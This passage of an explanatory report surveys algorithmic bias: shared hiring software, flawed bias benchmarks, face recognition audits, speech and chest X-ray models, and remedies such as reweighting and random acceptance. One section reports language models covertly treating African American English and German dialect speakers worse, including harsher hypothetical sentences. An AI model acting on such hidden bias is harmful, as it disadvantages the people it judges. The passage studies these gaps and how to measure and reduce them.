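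Some of this excess would occur without shared software, because a person who is unsuited to one job is often unsuited to similar ones. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, in which repeated rejections were about as common as chance predicted. But that experiment used résumés meant to be equally appealing, so it can't show how often separate employers would reject the same real people, who differ in ability.

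The researchers also simulated people applying more widely. When 495 pymetrics models scored 939 applicants, even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. In a more realistic version, people applied only to jobs connected to their earlier choices through other people's applications. They then needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

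Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people who miss out. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so the next firm hires the runner-up. If three candidates apply to two firms with one job each, and the algorithms rank candidates at random, a shared algorithm leaves a given candidate last, and so jobless, in two of the six possible rankings. With separate algorithms, the same candidate ends up jobless in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one in three either way.

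Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that sharing an algorithm makes it more likely that a whole group will be shut out. If every available algorithm ranks some group at the bottom, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude an entire group, but an unlucky combination of separate ones could. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in many.

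Hedden and Raghavan assume that algorithms rank all candidates and make the final choice. The pymetrics software only decides whom recruiters are likely to consider. With a fixed cut-off, separate algorithms would give more people a chance to pass at least once. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screen matters little unless it changes who gets the job. Bommasani and colleagues didn't have data on final hiring decisions, so their study can't show whether it does. But a faulty ranking can do harm even when the number of jobs is fixed. If shared software underrates Black applicants, they lose jobs to other people while total employment stays the same.

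Hedden and Raghavan accept two objections to shared algorithms. Several independent judgements can together identify better candidates than one judgement of similar quality, and separate algorithms try out a wider range of people, which produces information about candidates a single algorithm would ignore. In their simulations, separate algorithms did better than an ordinary shared one in both respects. A shared algorithm that combined all the separate ones chose the best candidates, though building one may be impractical. Hedden and Raghavan also note that separate algorithms tend to make similar mistakes because they often learn from overlapping data. An employer that switches vendors may therefore get a less independent judgement than it expects.

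### Bias tests that measure something else

Developers of language models often test for bias with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks use pairs of sentences meant to differ only in the group they mention or in whether they fit a stereotype. A model scores worse if it consistently assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks built from paired sentences. They found that the benchmarks often left unclear what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about what a stereotype is. Badly made pairs can also give misleading results. If one sentence calls a woman a bad driver and the other calls a man a bad cook, the sentences differ in both the person and the insult, so either could explain why a model scores one higher. If one sentence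 is also clumsier, the model may score the other higher just because it is better English.

Later work shows that weak measurement is common in language model benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks on subjects ranging from reasoning to computer code. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% included evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Without such a test, it is easy to mistake chance for bias. For example, a model with no preference would choose the stereotyped sentence in at least 56 of 100 pairs about 14% of the time.

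If two benchmarks measure the same kind of bias, they should rank models in a similar order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They compared rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Among bias benchmarks, the correlation was often close to zero or negative. A benchmark's design affected the rankings more than its subject did. Rankings on gender and race questions from the same benchmark were much more alike than rankings on gender questions from different benchmarks, with average correlations differing by 0.72.

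Benchmarks may disagree because they measure different kinds of bias. A model could write stereotyped stories but still treat job applicants equally, so low agreement doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. The evidence against a benchmark is stronger when its scores track something other than bias. BBQ, a widely used test, includes questions whose correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. In one, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly.

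Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. The difference was 0.18 among models released in or after October 2024. The researchers didn't separate reasoning from general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks. Either way, BBQ accuracy can rise because a model has become more capable, even if its bias hasn't changed.

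Suppose an older model wrongly names someone in 200 of 1,000 unanswerable BBQ questions, and 120 of those answers fit a stereotype. A newer model does so in only 20, but 18 of them fit a stereotype. Accuracy has risen from 80% to 98%, while the stereotyped share of the mistakes has grown from 60% to 90%. The newer model gives far fewer stereotyped answers, but it might still lean towards the stereotype in a task where it has to choose someone, such as ranking applicants. BBQ's separate bias score could help reveal this, but developers report it less often than accuracy, which is often the only bias result that companies publish for a new commercial model.

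Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has models predict whether a person of a given race, sex, age and education earns more than $50,000 a year, and gives a worse score if the predictions differ more between groups. A model that has learned more about real pay inequality may therefore look more biased. The benchmark's rankings of models correlated more strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks than with those on other bias benchmarks, and the correlation with knowledge benchmarks was negative, as would be expected under this explanation.

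A company's choice of test can determine which model looks least biased. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that widely used methods ranked the same models differently. *HALF* (2025), which combines 12 datasets chosen to reflect realistic uses, reports that models with little bias in one field often show severe bias in another. An employer that wants a model to screen applicants needs to test it on applications for the jobs it is filling, because a good score on questions about gym-goers is weak evidence of how the model will treat applicants.

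## Evidence that bias recurs

A single test of one model can show a gap between groups, but showing that the gap recurs requires several tests similar enough to compare. The hiring study, for instance, covers one vendor's software over four years, so it can't show how another vendor's models would treat the same applicants.

### What would count as recurrence

The most direct evidence comes from running the same test on new systems year after year. The people, photographs and scoring stay fixed, so any change in the results must come from the systems. But developers may learn to do well on a test they know, while the bias remains for people outside it.

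Comparable tests of systems from unrelated developers can show whether a gap comes from common practice or from one company's mistake. But those developers may still have trained their systems on the same photographs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that academic face recognition systems are generally trained on photographs of public figures, in collections such as MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft withdrew in 2019.

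The tests also need to compare the same groups on the same task and count the same kind of error. A program that mistakes women for men and a program that confuses one woman with another both fail women, but the two faults may be unrelated. Each group's error rate matters, as well as the ratio between those rates.

Finally, the gap has to be larger than chance would produce. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model judged replies that speech models gave to people with six different accents. In 238 comparisons, it picked the reply to the Eastern European speaker as the worst 52 times and the reply to the Chinese speaker 45 times. If the model had no preference, each accent would come last about 40 times. The statistical analysis found no accent that differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the counts only suggest a bias.

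### The first face audits

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

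| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies in the first audit had improved, perhaps because of the publicity. Their improvement shows that a large gap can shrink within about a year. Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the audit, made no errors on lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women about as often as the first three companies had in the first audit. This is good evidence that the bias recurs, since five companies' systems showed a gap in the same direction on the same photographs. Nobody can repeat the audit with the same five companies, because IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial analysis in 2020 and Microsoft retired its gender classifier in 2022.

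These audits did not test face recognition, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that studies of gender classification were widely cited as proof that face recognition was inaccurate. They tested recognition directly, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people.

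*Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*, a 2019 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, found that rates of false matches, in which the algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. In good-quality photographs from immigration applications, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Rates were higher for women than for men, and higher for children and the elderly than for the middle-aged. Rates of false non-matches, in which the algorithm fails to recognise someone, usually varied by a factor of less than three.

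### One threshold, different false match rates

A face recognition algorithm turns each photograph into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. The owner almost always sets one threshold for everybody, because the system usually can't adjust it to the person in the picture.

Suppose that similarity scores for photographs of two different people average 40 in group A and 50 in group B, and are normally distributed in both groups with a standard deviation of 10. If the owner sets the match threshold at 80, about 1 pair in 31,600 will reach it in group A, where it is four standard deviations above the average. About 1 pair in 740 will reach it in group B, where it is three standard deviations above. The 10-point difference in average scores therefore produces a 43-fold difference in false match rates.

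If the owner raises the threshold to 90, the system will miss more genuine matches but make fewer false ones in both groups, at about 1 in 3.5 million for A and 1 in 31,600 for B. The ratio between the two rates, however, grows from 43 to 110. A gap in false match rates therefore depends on the threshold as well as the algorithm, and two tests that use different thresholds can produce gaps of different sizes.

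Real algorithms behave in a similar way. *Face Recognition*, a NIST presentation (Grother, 2026), shows results for men aged 20 to 35 from one algorithm by the company Innovatrics. NIST set the threshold to give 1 false match in about 33,000 comparisons overall.

| Where both men were born | False matches |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
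| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

The algorithm is about 15 times as likely to match two Ghanaian men by mistake as it is to match two Polish men by mistake. It confuses a Ghanaian with a Pole in at most 1 in a million comparisons. Most of the risk of a false match comes from comparing people of the same origin, so a test that pairs people at random would miss much of it.

### Why the scores differ

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* suggests that a group's scores can shift when too few of its members appear in the training photographs. The best evidence is that East Asian faces had high false match rates in most of the algorithms Grother and colleagues tested in 2019, but low rates in a number of algorithms developed in China. If East Asian faces were simply harder to tell apart, they would be harder for those algorithms too. The Chinese developers presumably had more East Asian faces to train on, though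 they may have done other things differently.

False non-matches seem to have a different cause. In US police mugshots, taken with standardised equipment, Black and White people had the lowest false non-match rates. In lower-quality photographs taken at border crossings, the rates were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. NIST points to poor lighting of dark skin and to cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people. Better training data might therefore reduce false matches but not false non-matches, which depend more on how cameras are installed.

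### What has narrowed in face recognition

Some gaps between demographic groups were already very small in 2019. Grother and colleagues reported that some developers' highly accurate algorithms for searching databases had no detectable differences in false positives. *The Critics Were Wrong* (McLaughlin and Castro, 2020), a report from a US think tank, uses the same data to argue that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. At a threshold that gave White men 1 false match in 10,000, more than half of the 17 leading one-to-one algorithms gave Black men, Asian men and White women no more than 3 in 10,000. At another threshold, seven of the algorithms showed no difference between these four groups.

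McLaughlin and Castro also warn that ratios can make tiny differences look alarming. One algorithm falsely matched American Indian women 13 times as often as White men, but the women's rate was still barely more than 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons. This point is fair for unlocking a phone, where the system makes a single comparison, but weaker for searches. If a system compares a woman with 1,000 similar women in a database, a rate of 1 in 10,000 gives her about a 10% chance of a false match. At one thirteenth of that rate, the chance would be below 1%.

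Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias* reported in 2022 that bias had decreased, although NIST had trouble measuring by how much. Error rates still differed between groups. NIST compared each algorithm's false match rate for its worst-served group with a geometric mean across all groups, and the ratio ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. The company Corsight, whose ratio was 20.63, announced that its result countered claims of bias. For false non-matches, nearly all the ratios were between 1 and 2.

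NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (December 2025) gives an example from tests of database searches in which the rate of false matches for East Asian women was about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another example, the rate for West African women was 19 times as high, and in a third, rates were no more than three times as high. These figures depend partly on who is in the database, because a larger group offers more chances of a false match. NIST's database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If each search consists of many separate comparisons, adjusting for group size reduces the 200-fold difference to roughly 60-fold and raises the 19-fold difference to roughly 50-fold.

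In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the gaps remained in September 2026, after seven years in which different companies took the lead. Overall accuracy improved greatly over the same period, with error rates roughly halving every two years in some evaluations, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A group whose false match rate is many times the average may therefore still get fewer false matches than it did in 2019. For the related task of estimating age from a face, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest algorithms.

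### Searching the British police database

NIST tests algorithms in a laboratory, but deployed systems may use older algorithms or looser thresholds. British police search a national database of custody photographs for people who resemble a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the algorithm the police used, and the government published the results in December 2025. At a low threshold, searches for people who were not in the database returned false matches for 0.04% of White people, 4.0% of Asian people and 5.5% of Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

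Police leaders had earlier raised the threshold to reduce the bias. According to documents obtained by journalists, the share of searches that returned a possible match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the change about a month later. Some of the lost leads would have been false, but the police could not tell which without investigating them. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm and that independent tests had found no statistically significant bias in it.

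This case closely fits NIST's findings, although another institute ran the test on different photographs. It also shows how a gap can persist in deployed systems after better algorithms exist. Officers are supposed to check a match before making an arrest, but the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that followed a mistaken match. Most of those arrested were Black. In several cases, police had relied on poor photographs or ignored contrary evidence, so the algorithm's error was only part of the cause.

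### Speech: from transcribing to judging

The usual starting point for speech is a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 White Americans through transcription services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the services got 35% of Black speakers' words wrong and 19% of White speakers'. The error rates were 27% and 15% for the most accurate service, and 45% and 23% for the least accurate. Better technology therefore reduced errors for both groups, but the ratio between their error rates stayed close to two.

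All five companies' speech recognition services had the same problem, which suggests a shared practice. Koenecke and colleagues compared error rates on identical short phrases spoken by Black and White speakers. The rate for Black speakers was still about twice as high, so grammar and vocabulary could not explain the gap. They concluded that the errors came from how the speech sounded, probably because the services had been trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

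Later results are mixed. Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025) reported that major systems still made far more errors for Black speakers than for White speakers. Awobade (2026) found that speech models' performance varied widely across the African languages they officially support. Further training on three Nigerian languages cut one model's errors by up to 54%, which would turn an error rate of 50% into 23%. The original developers could have collected the data used for this training.

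*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found no significant difference in transcription errors between monolingual and multilingual English speakers in Britain. But its models for detecting cognitive decline from recordings wrongly flagged healthy multilingual speakers more often. Differences in how the two groups referred to places and to public figures, such as British prime ministers, may have contributed. A developer who tested only transcription accuracy would have thought the system was fair. This was a pilot study, so it is better evidence that such a gap can occur than of how large it usually is.

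Newer models respond directly to the recording, without a transcript, so an accent can influence the answer even if the model recognizes every word. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much such models' answers varied with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on a second collection of recordings, which had different sentences and speakers with different first languages. In both collections, accent made the most difference when the models gave advice and the least when they reviewed candidates, with average scores of 8.25 and 1.97 on the second collection. The models most sensitive to accent in one collection also tended to be the most sensitive in the other, with a correlation of 0.76.

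The repetition makes it unlikely that the result came from a quirk of the first recordings, although the second collection had only 24 speakers. But both tests used the same models, so they don't show that the bias returns in later models. Also, an answer that varies with accent is not always worse.

None of these later studies repeats Koenecke and colleagues' comparison, and because their speakers differ so much from the original ones, they cannot show how much the gap in transcription accuracy between Black and White Americans has narrowed. They do suggest that equal accuracy, where developers achieve it, will not be enough to eliminate bias.

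### Missed disease in chest X-rays

In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays and looked for underdiagnosis, meaning cases where a model reports nothing wrong with a patient who is ill. The models underdiagnosed groups that already receive worse care, including women and Black and Hispanic patients. The rates were even higher for patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. A hospital that used such a model to decide which scans doctors read first would make these patients wait longer.

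Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that faults in the data could produce the same pattern. The labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, and it may have made more mistakes for some groups. The groups may also have differed in their illnesses. Suppose a model finds 90% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. If three quarters of the ill patients in group A have severe disease, the model finds 80% of A's cases. If only half of those in group B do, it finds 70%. The model misses a larger share of patients in B even though it already treats the groups alike, so retraining it to do so would change nothing. Patients in B are still worse off, and a model that detected mild disease better would help them most.

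The gap has since appeared in a newer kind of model. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied a model that learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without labels for each disease. The model could match specialists in overall accuracy, but it underdiagnosed marginalised groups compared with board-certified radiologists, and Black women were among the worst affected. The comparison strengthens the finding because the radiologists saw the same images. If disease were merely harder to see in some patients, the radiologists should have missed more of it too.

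The new model is not fully independent of the old ones because it was trained on MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had also used. The gap persisted after a change in training method, but in both kinds of model it may have come from the same patients and doctors' reports.

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), another team led by Yang found that existing correction methods could reduce such gaps within one hospital's data with little loss of accuracy. But the corrected models often stopped being fair when the researchers tested them on patients from elsewhere. A hospital that buys a corrected model may therefore see the gap return, even if the developer's own tests were sound.

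### Dialect prejudice in language models

Language models have become much less likely to express open prejudice, which makes the remaining bias harder to see. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that psychologists use to study attitudes to accents. They gave models pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in mainstream American English. Without mentioning race, they asked what the writer was like, what job the writer might have, or how a court should treat them.

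The language models that Hofmann and colleagues tested associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. In murder cases where the sentence was either life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used mainstream English. The adjectives they linked to the dialect were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people. Yet when asked openly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly positive descriptions.

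Training on human ratings had reduced the open bias but not the hidden bias. This is probably because annotators can recognise and reject an insult to Black people, but seldom see a reply that treats someone worse because of a verb ending. The court cases were artificial, and no judge uses a model in this way. The results are more relevant to tasks such as sorting written job applications, where a model reads people's own words.

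A similar bias has appeared in another language. Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that every model they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits and made less favourable decisions about them. Since these speakers are mostly White, American racial stereotypes cannot be the whole explanation. Models may also learn the general contempt for non-standard language that is common in human writing. Unlike the earlier study, the German study found more bias when it told the models that someone spoke a dialect than when it showed them the dialect.

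Two 2026 studies, one by Kou and colleagues and the other titled *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, showed that models tend to replace the dialect with mainstream English. This doesn't establish that the models would also give its speakers worse jobs or longer prison sentences, because neither study asked them to judge anyone. Testing that would require repeating the original experiment on the same models.

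### What the published record leaves out

Researchers have less reason to submit a study that finds no gap, and journals have less reason to accept it. If 20 teams each test for a gap that doesn't exist, at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will find a gap. Readers who see only that team's paper will be misled. This problem matters most for speech and language models, where the evidence consists of many small studies that use different tests.

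The NIST record is more trustworthy in this respect because the institute reports results for every algorithm it tests, whether or not they show a gap. However, companies choose what to submit, and the submitted algorithms are not always the ones they sell. Still, the evidence for recurrence is strongest in face recognition. In the other three fields, the evidence shows that gaps exist more clearly than it shows how their size has changed over time.

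Even NIST hasn't used one measure throughout its record. In 2019 it mainly compared groups with each other, while in 2022 it compared the worst-served group with an average, so the two sets of numbers can't be plotted on the same graph. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research that found no single measure could reliably assess bias in these systems. Someone claiming that a gap has closed, or that it hasn't, can often find a measure that supports the claim.

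Similar gaps can have unrelated causes. Black people have faced higher error rates from transcription services, chest X-ray models and face recognition, but a shortage of voice recordings that could explain the transcription errors would not explain a tumour missed on an X-ray. A shared cause is more plausible within one field, though even there it may lie outside the models. Two hospitals could build models separately, and both models could underestimate illness in Black patients because they rely on pulse oximeters, which can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin.

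## Better ways to collect, label and measure

Similar gaps can have unrelated causes, so a remedy that closes one gap may do nothing for another. The table matches common remedies to the faults they address, though few of these remedies have a track record in live decisions.

| Fault | Remedy | Main cost | Where people have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people from a group | Recruit them | Money and fraud checks | Finished datasets that test existing models |
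| Too few people from a group | Give their examples more weight | Precision | Theory, benchmarks and past records |
| Biased labels | Choose annotators who know the material and keep every answer | Higher pay, smaller pool | Experiments and published datasets |
| Poor target variable | Compare it with a better measure | New measurements | Past records |
| Selective labels | Accept some cases at random | Losses on those cases | Real loans |
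| Faults inherited from old datasets | Documentation, versions and withdrawal | Years of upkeep | Published datasets, with no measured effect on bias |
| A gap in a finished model | Adjust its outputs | Accuracy, and sometimes harm to another group | Police face searches, where the fix did not last |

### Recruiting people on purpose

A developer can decide which groups a dataset should contain and then recruit them, instead of using whoever happens to be online. Sony AI did this for FHIBE, a collection of photographs for testing vision models. It hired data vendors to find participants, who signed a consent form explaining how others would use their pictures and reported their own age, ancestry and skin tone. Vendors had to pay them at least the local minimum wage, and participants can withdraw their pictures at any time and keep the money. The first release has 10,318 photographs of 1,981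 people from 81 countries and territories (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*).

*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that vendors did not meet the target of roughly equal numbers of people in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry. The dataset has too many young people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. The rules also excluded residents of mainland China and four US states, and anyone who did not pass a short English test.

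To build FHIBE, Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 photographs and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. It rejected nearly two thirds of the photographs, many of them for poor quality or faulty consent forms, so each one it kept cost about $74, not counting the time of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers involved. Even at the vendors' average price of $10.75 per photograph, a collection as large as CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs would cost $4.3 billion. For now, planned recruitment therefore suits test sets better than training sets. FHIBE's terms forbid using it to train models, except for work on detecting or reducing bias.

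Paying people fairly may also have encouraged fraud. Vendors offered more for groups that were hard to recruit, which gave people a reason to send in someone else's picture. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious photographs. These were more likely to show older or lighter-skinned people, so removing them left even fewer pictures of groups that were already scarce. When they checked 400 of the remaining participants by hand, they found pictures of 14 of them online.

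FHIBE's detailed descriptions help to explain gaps in accuracy as well as measure them. Three face-matching models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, and the researchers traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles. A developer could therefore train a model to handle changes of hairstyle instead of just collecting more women's faces. But people who photograph themselves for a dataset tend to stand close to the camera and in the middle of the picture. Models did better on FHIBE than on web photographs in many tasks, so the dataset may understate how often models fail elsewhere.

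### Giving scarce examples more weight

If recruiting more people is too expensive, a developer can make the existing examples count for more. The usual weight is

weight = group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the sample

Suppose group B makes up 20% of a bank's applicants but only 50 of the 1,000 people in its sample, and everyone else is in group A. Each person in B gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4, and each person in A gets 0.80 ÷ 0.95 = 0.84. The weighted sample now has the right proportions, but it contains no new information about B. If one of the 50 is unusual, that person's data counts four times in training.

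Statisticians express the loss of precision as an effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² ÷ 1,474, or about 679. An average over the whole weighted sample is about as precise as one from 679 people drawn in the right proportions.

Reweighting a dataset can't make up for people who are missing from it altogether. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a reweighted set of past borrowers still contains only people the lender accepted. Weighting also assumes that the recorded features explain who is missing, which fails if loan officers acted on things they never wrote down.

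*Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes another version, which sets a separate weight for each combination of group and label. Suppose 300 of 600 people in group A have positive labels, but only 100 of 400 in group B do. Weights of 0.8 for A's positives, 1.2 for A's negatives, 1.6 for B's positives and 0.8 for B's negatives bring both groups to 40% positive. This helps if the groups have the same true rate of positives and the recorded labels are wrong, but it hides a real difference if B's true rate is lower.

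### Labels from people who know the material

Recruiting annotators who speak a dialect makes it less likely that most annotators will misread it. If the developer also keeps each annotator's answers and records who speaks the dialect, later users of the dataset can see where annotators disagreed and decide whose reading should count.

Both parts of this remedy have drawbacks. Speakers of a dialect are harder to find than general crowdworkers and may charge more, and collecting several answers per example multiplies the cost of labeling. Publishing annotators' details can also make them identifiable when the pool is small. Sap and colleagues showed that information about a tweet's dialect changes annotators' answers, but they did not show how much fairer a model trained on better-informed labels would be.

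FHIBE stores each annotator's answers separately under an anonymous number, along with any personal details the annotator chose to share. If a checker disagreed with a participant about a visible trait such as eye colour, the dataset keeps both answers. Annotators from different vendors agreed only about 70% of the time on such traits, so merging their answers into one label would have hidden a lot of uncertainty.

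A developer who can't afford to relabel everything can start with a sample. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, a comparison with correct outlines showed much more clearly whether the training labels were biased, and in which direction, than a check that used only the faulty ones. Three automatic methods of making the model fairer brought little or no improvement on celebrity photographs. This is one experiment with artificial errors, but it suggests spending money first on a small set of trustworthy labels.

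Sometimes the only labels are old judgements, such as admission scores, and nobody knows what the correct labels would have been. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied this problem using 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, and trained a model on the altered scores.

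The model saw each application as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to summarise a text. The researchers had left out the applicant's gender, but another model could still work it out from the embeddings almost perfectly. To measure the bias, they rewrote each application to seem male and then female, and compared the model's scores. Their theory gives the difference as

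male version − female version ≈ −0.64 + 2b × 0.91

The first number is the bias without any tampering, which slightly favoured women. The 0.91 measures how strongly the rewriting changed the model's guess about gender. With b = 2, the same applicant scores about three points higher as a man. Removing names and pronouns may not solve this because other traces of gender remain.

Isley and colleagues instead drew up hundreds of criteria, such as past courses, grades and work experience. A language model scored every application on each, and the prediction used those scores in place of the embedding. The selections had smaller gaps between men and women, and the selected applicants had higher original scores from the officers. The method gives a model fewer clues to gender that are unrelated to merit. It still depends on experts choosing good criteria and on the language model scoring everyone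 fairly. The researchers tested it only on past applications to which they had added bias.

### Auditing the target before training

A target audit checks whether people with equal need or ability get equal values on the quantity a model will predict. The developer writes down the construct, lists the recorded quantities that could represent it, and finds who would rank highest on each. Ceccon and colleagues advise practitioners to look for several target variables for this reason. The comparison takes little work because the records already exist. In the care-management study, the comparison alone showed that predicting illness instead of cost would nearly double the share of selected patients who were Black.

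If the candidates disagree, the records alone can't show which is right. The developer then needs a better measure for a random subsample. Suppose a hospital examines 300 randomly chosen patients from each group and divides each person's yearly spending by their need for care. The average is $1,000 per unit of need in group A and $800 in group B, with a standard deviation of $900 in both. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

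1.96 × 900 × √(1/300 + 1/300) ≈ $144

The gap is therefore $200, give or take $144, so the hospital can be fairly confident that spending understates need in B. With only 100 patients from each group, the margin would be about $249, and the hospital couldn't tell whether it does. At $300 an examination, the larger study costs $180,000, which is a lot for one clinic but little for a company selling software to hundreds of hospitals.

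The better measure must not have the same flaw as the proxy, so counting diagnoses won't work. Patients who refuse the examination may also differ from those who accept it.

An organisation that buys a model usually has to check what it predicts before signing the contract. Many colleges buy software that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can help them. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues note in *Fairness Theatre* (2026) that the risk of dropping out is not a reliable proxy for needing help, but the vendor chooses what the model predicts and the college can't change it.

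### Accepting some cases at random

Only new outcomes can fully repair selective labels, and collecting them means accepting people the current rule would refuse. Kreditech, a German lender, granted 1,967 small loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that these borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those the lender had accepted normally.

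If 10% of ordinary borrowers default, and each default loses six times what a good loan earns, a hundred ordinary loans make a profit of 90 − 60 = 30 units, where one unit is the profit on a good loan. A hundred unscored loans with 17 defaults lose 19 units (83 − 102 = −19).

The lender can spend less by randomizing only among the applicants it would otherwise refuse. If there are 10,000 of them and it approves 2% at random, it makes 200 loans, each representing 50 applicants. If 120 of the 200 borrowers repay, then about 60% of the 10,000 would have repaid, give or take 7 percentage points. But if only 50 of the 200 come from group B, the margin of error for that group is about 14 points, so the lender may need several years of such loans to measure a gap between groups.

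Kozodoi and colleagues used a sample of randomly approved loans to test cheaper methods. Adding guesses about how refused applicants would have behaved to the training data improved the model only modestly. Accounting for refused applicants when evaluating the model helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the lender used the results to decide how many people to accept. Tests on previously accepted customers gave misleading results, so the researchers needed the random loans to judge the methods properly. However, they measured accuracy and profit, and a more profitable model does not necessarily treat groups more equally.

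A borrower who defaults on a randomly approved loan may lose savings and a good credit record, so the experiment can harm borrowers as well as cost the lender money. Refusing everyone in a misjudged group also does harm, but nobody records it. Random acceptance seems easiest to defend for small loans, job interviews and extra medical tests. For bail, randomly releasing dangerous people could get someone hurt, and randomly jailing people would be unjust.

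A developer can also explore less randomly. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, built a model to choose applicants for first interviews at a large US company. The model adds a bonus for uncertainty to each applicant's predicted chance of being hired. If two applicants both have a predicted chance of 20%, but the second estimate is much less certain, the model picks the second applicant because that interview will provide more information.

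| Who chooses | Black and Hispanic share of those interviewed | Share of those interviewed whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

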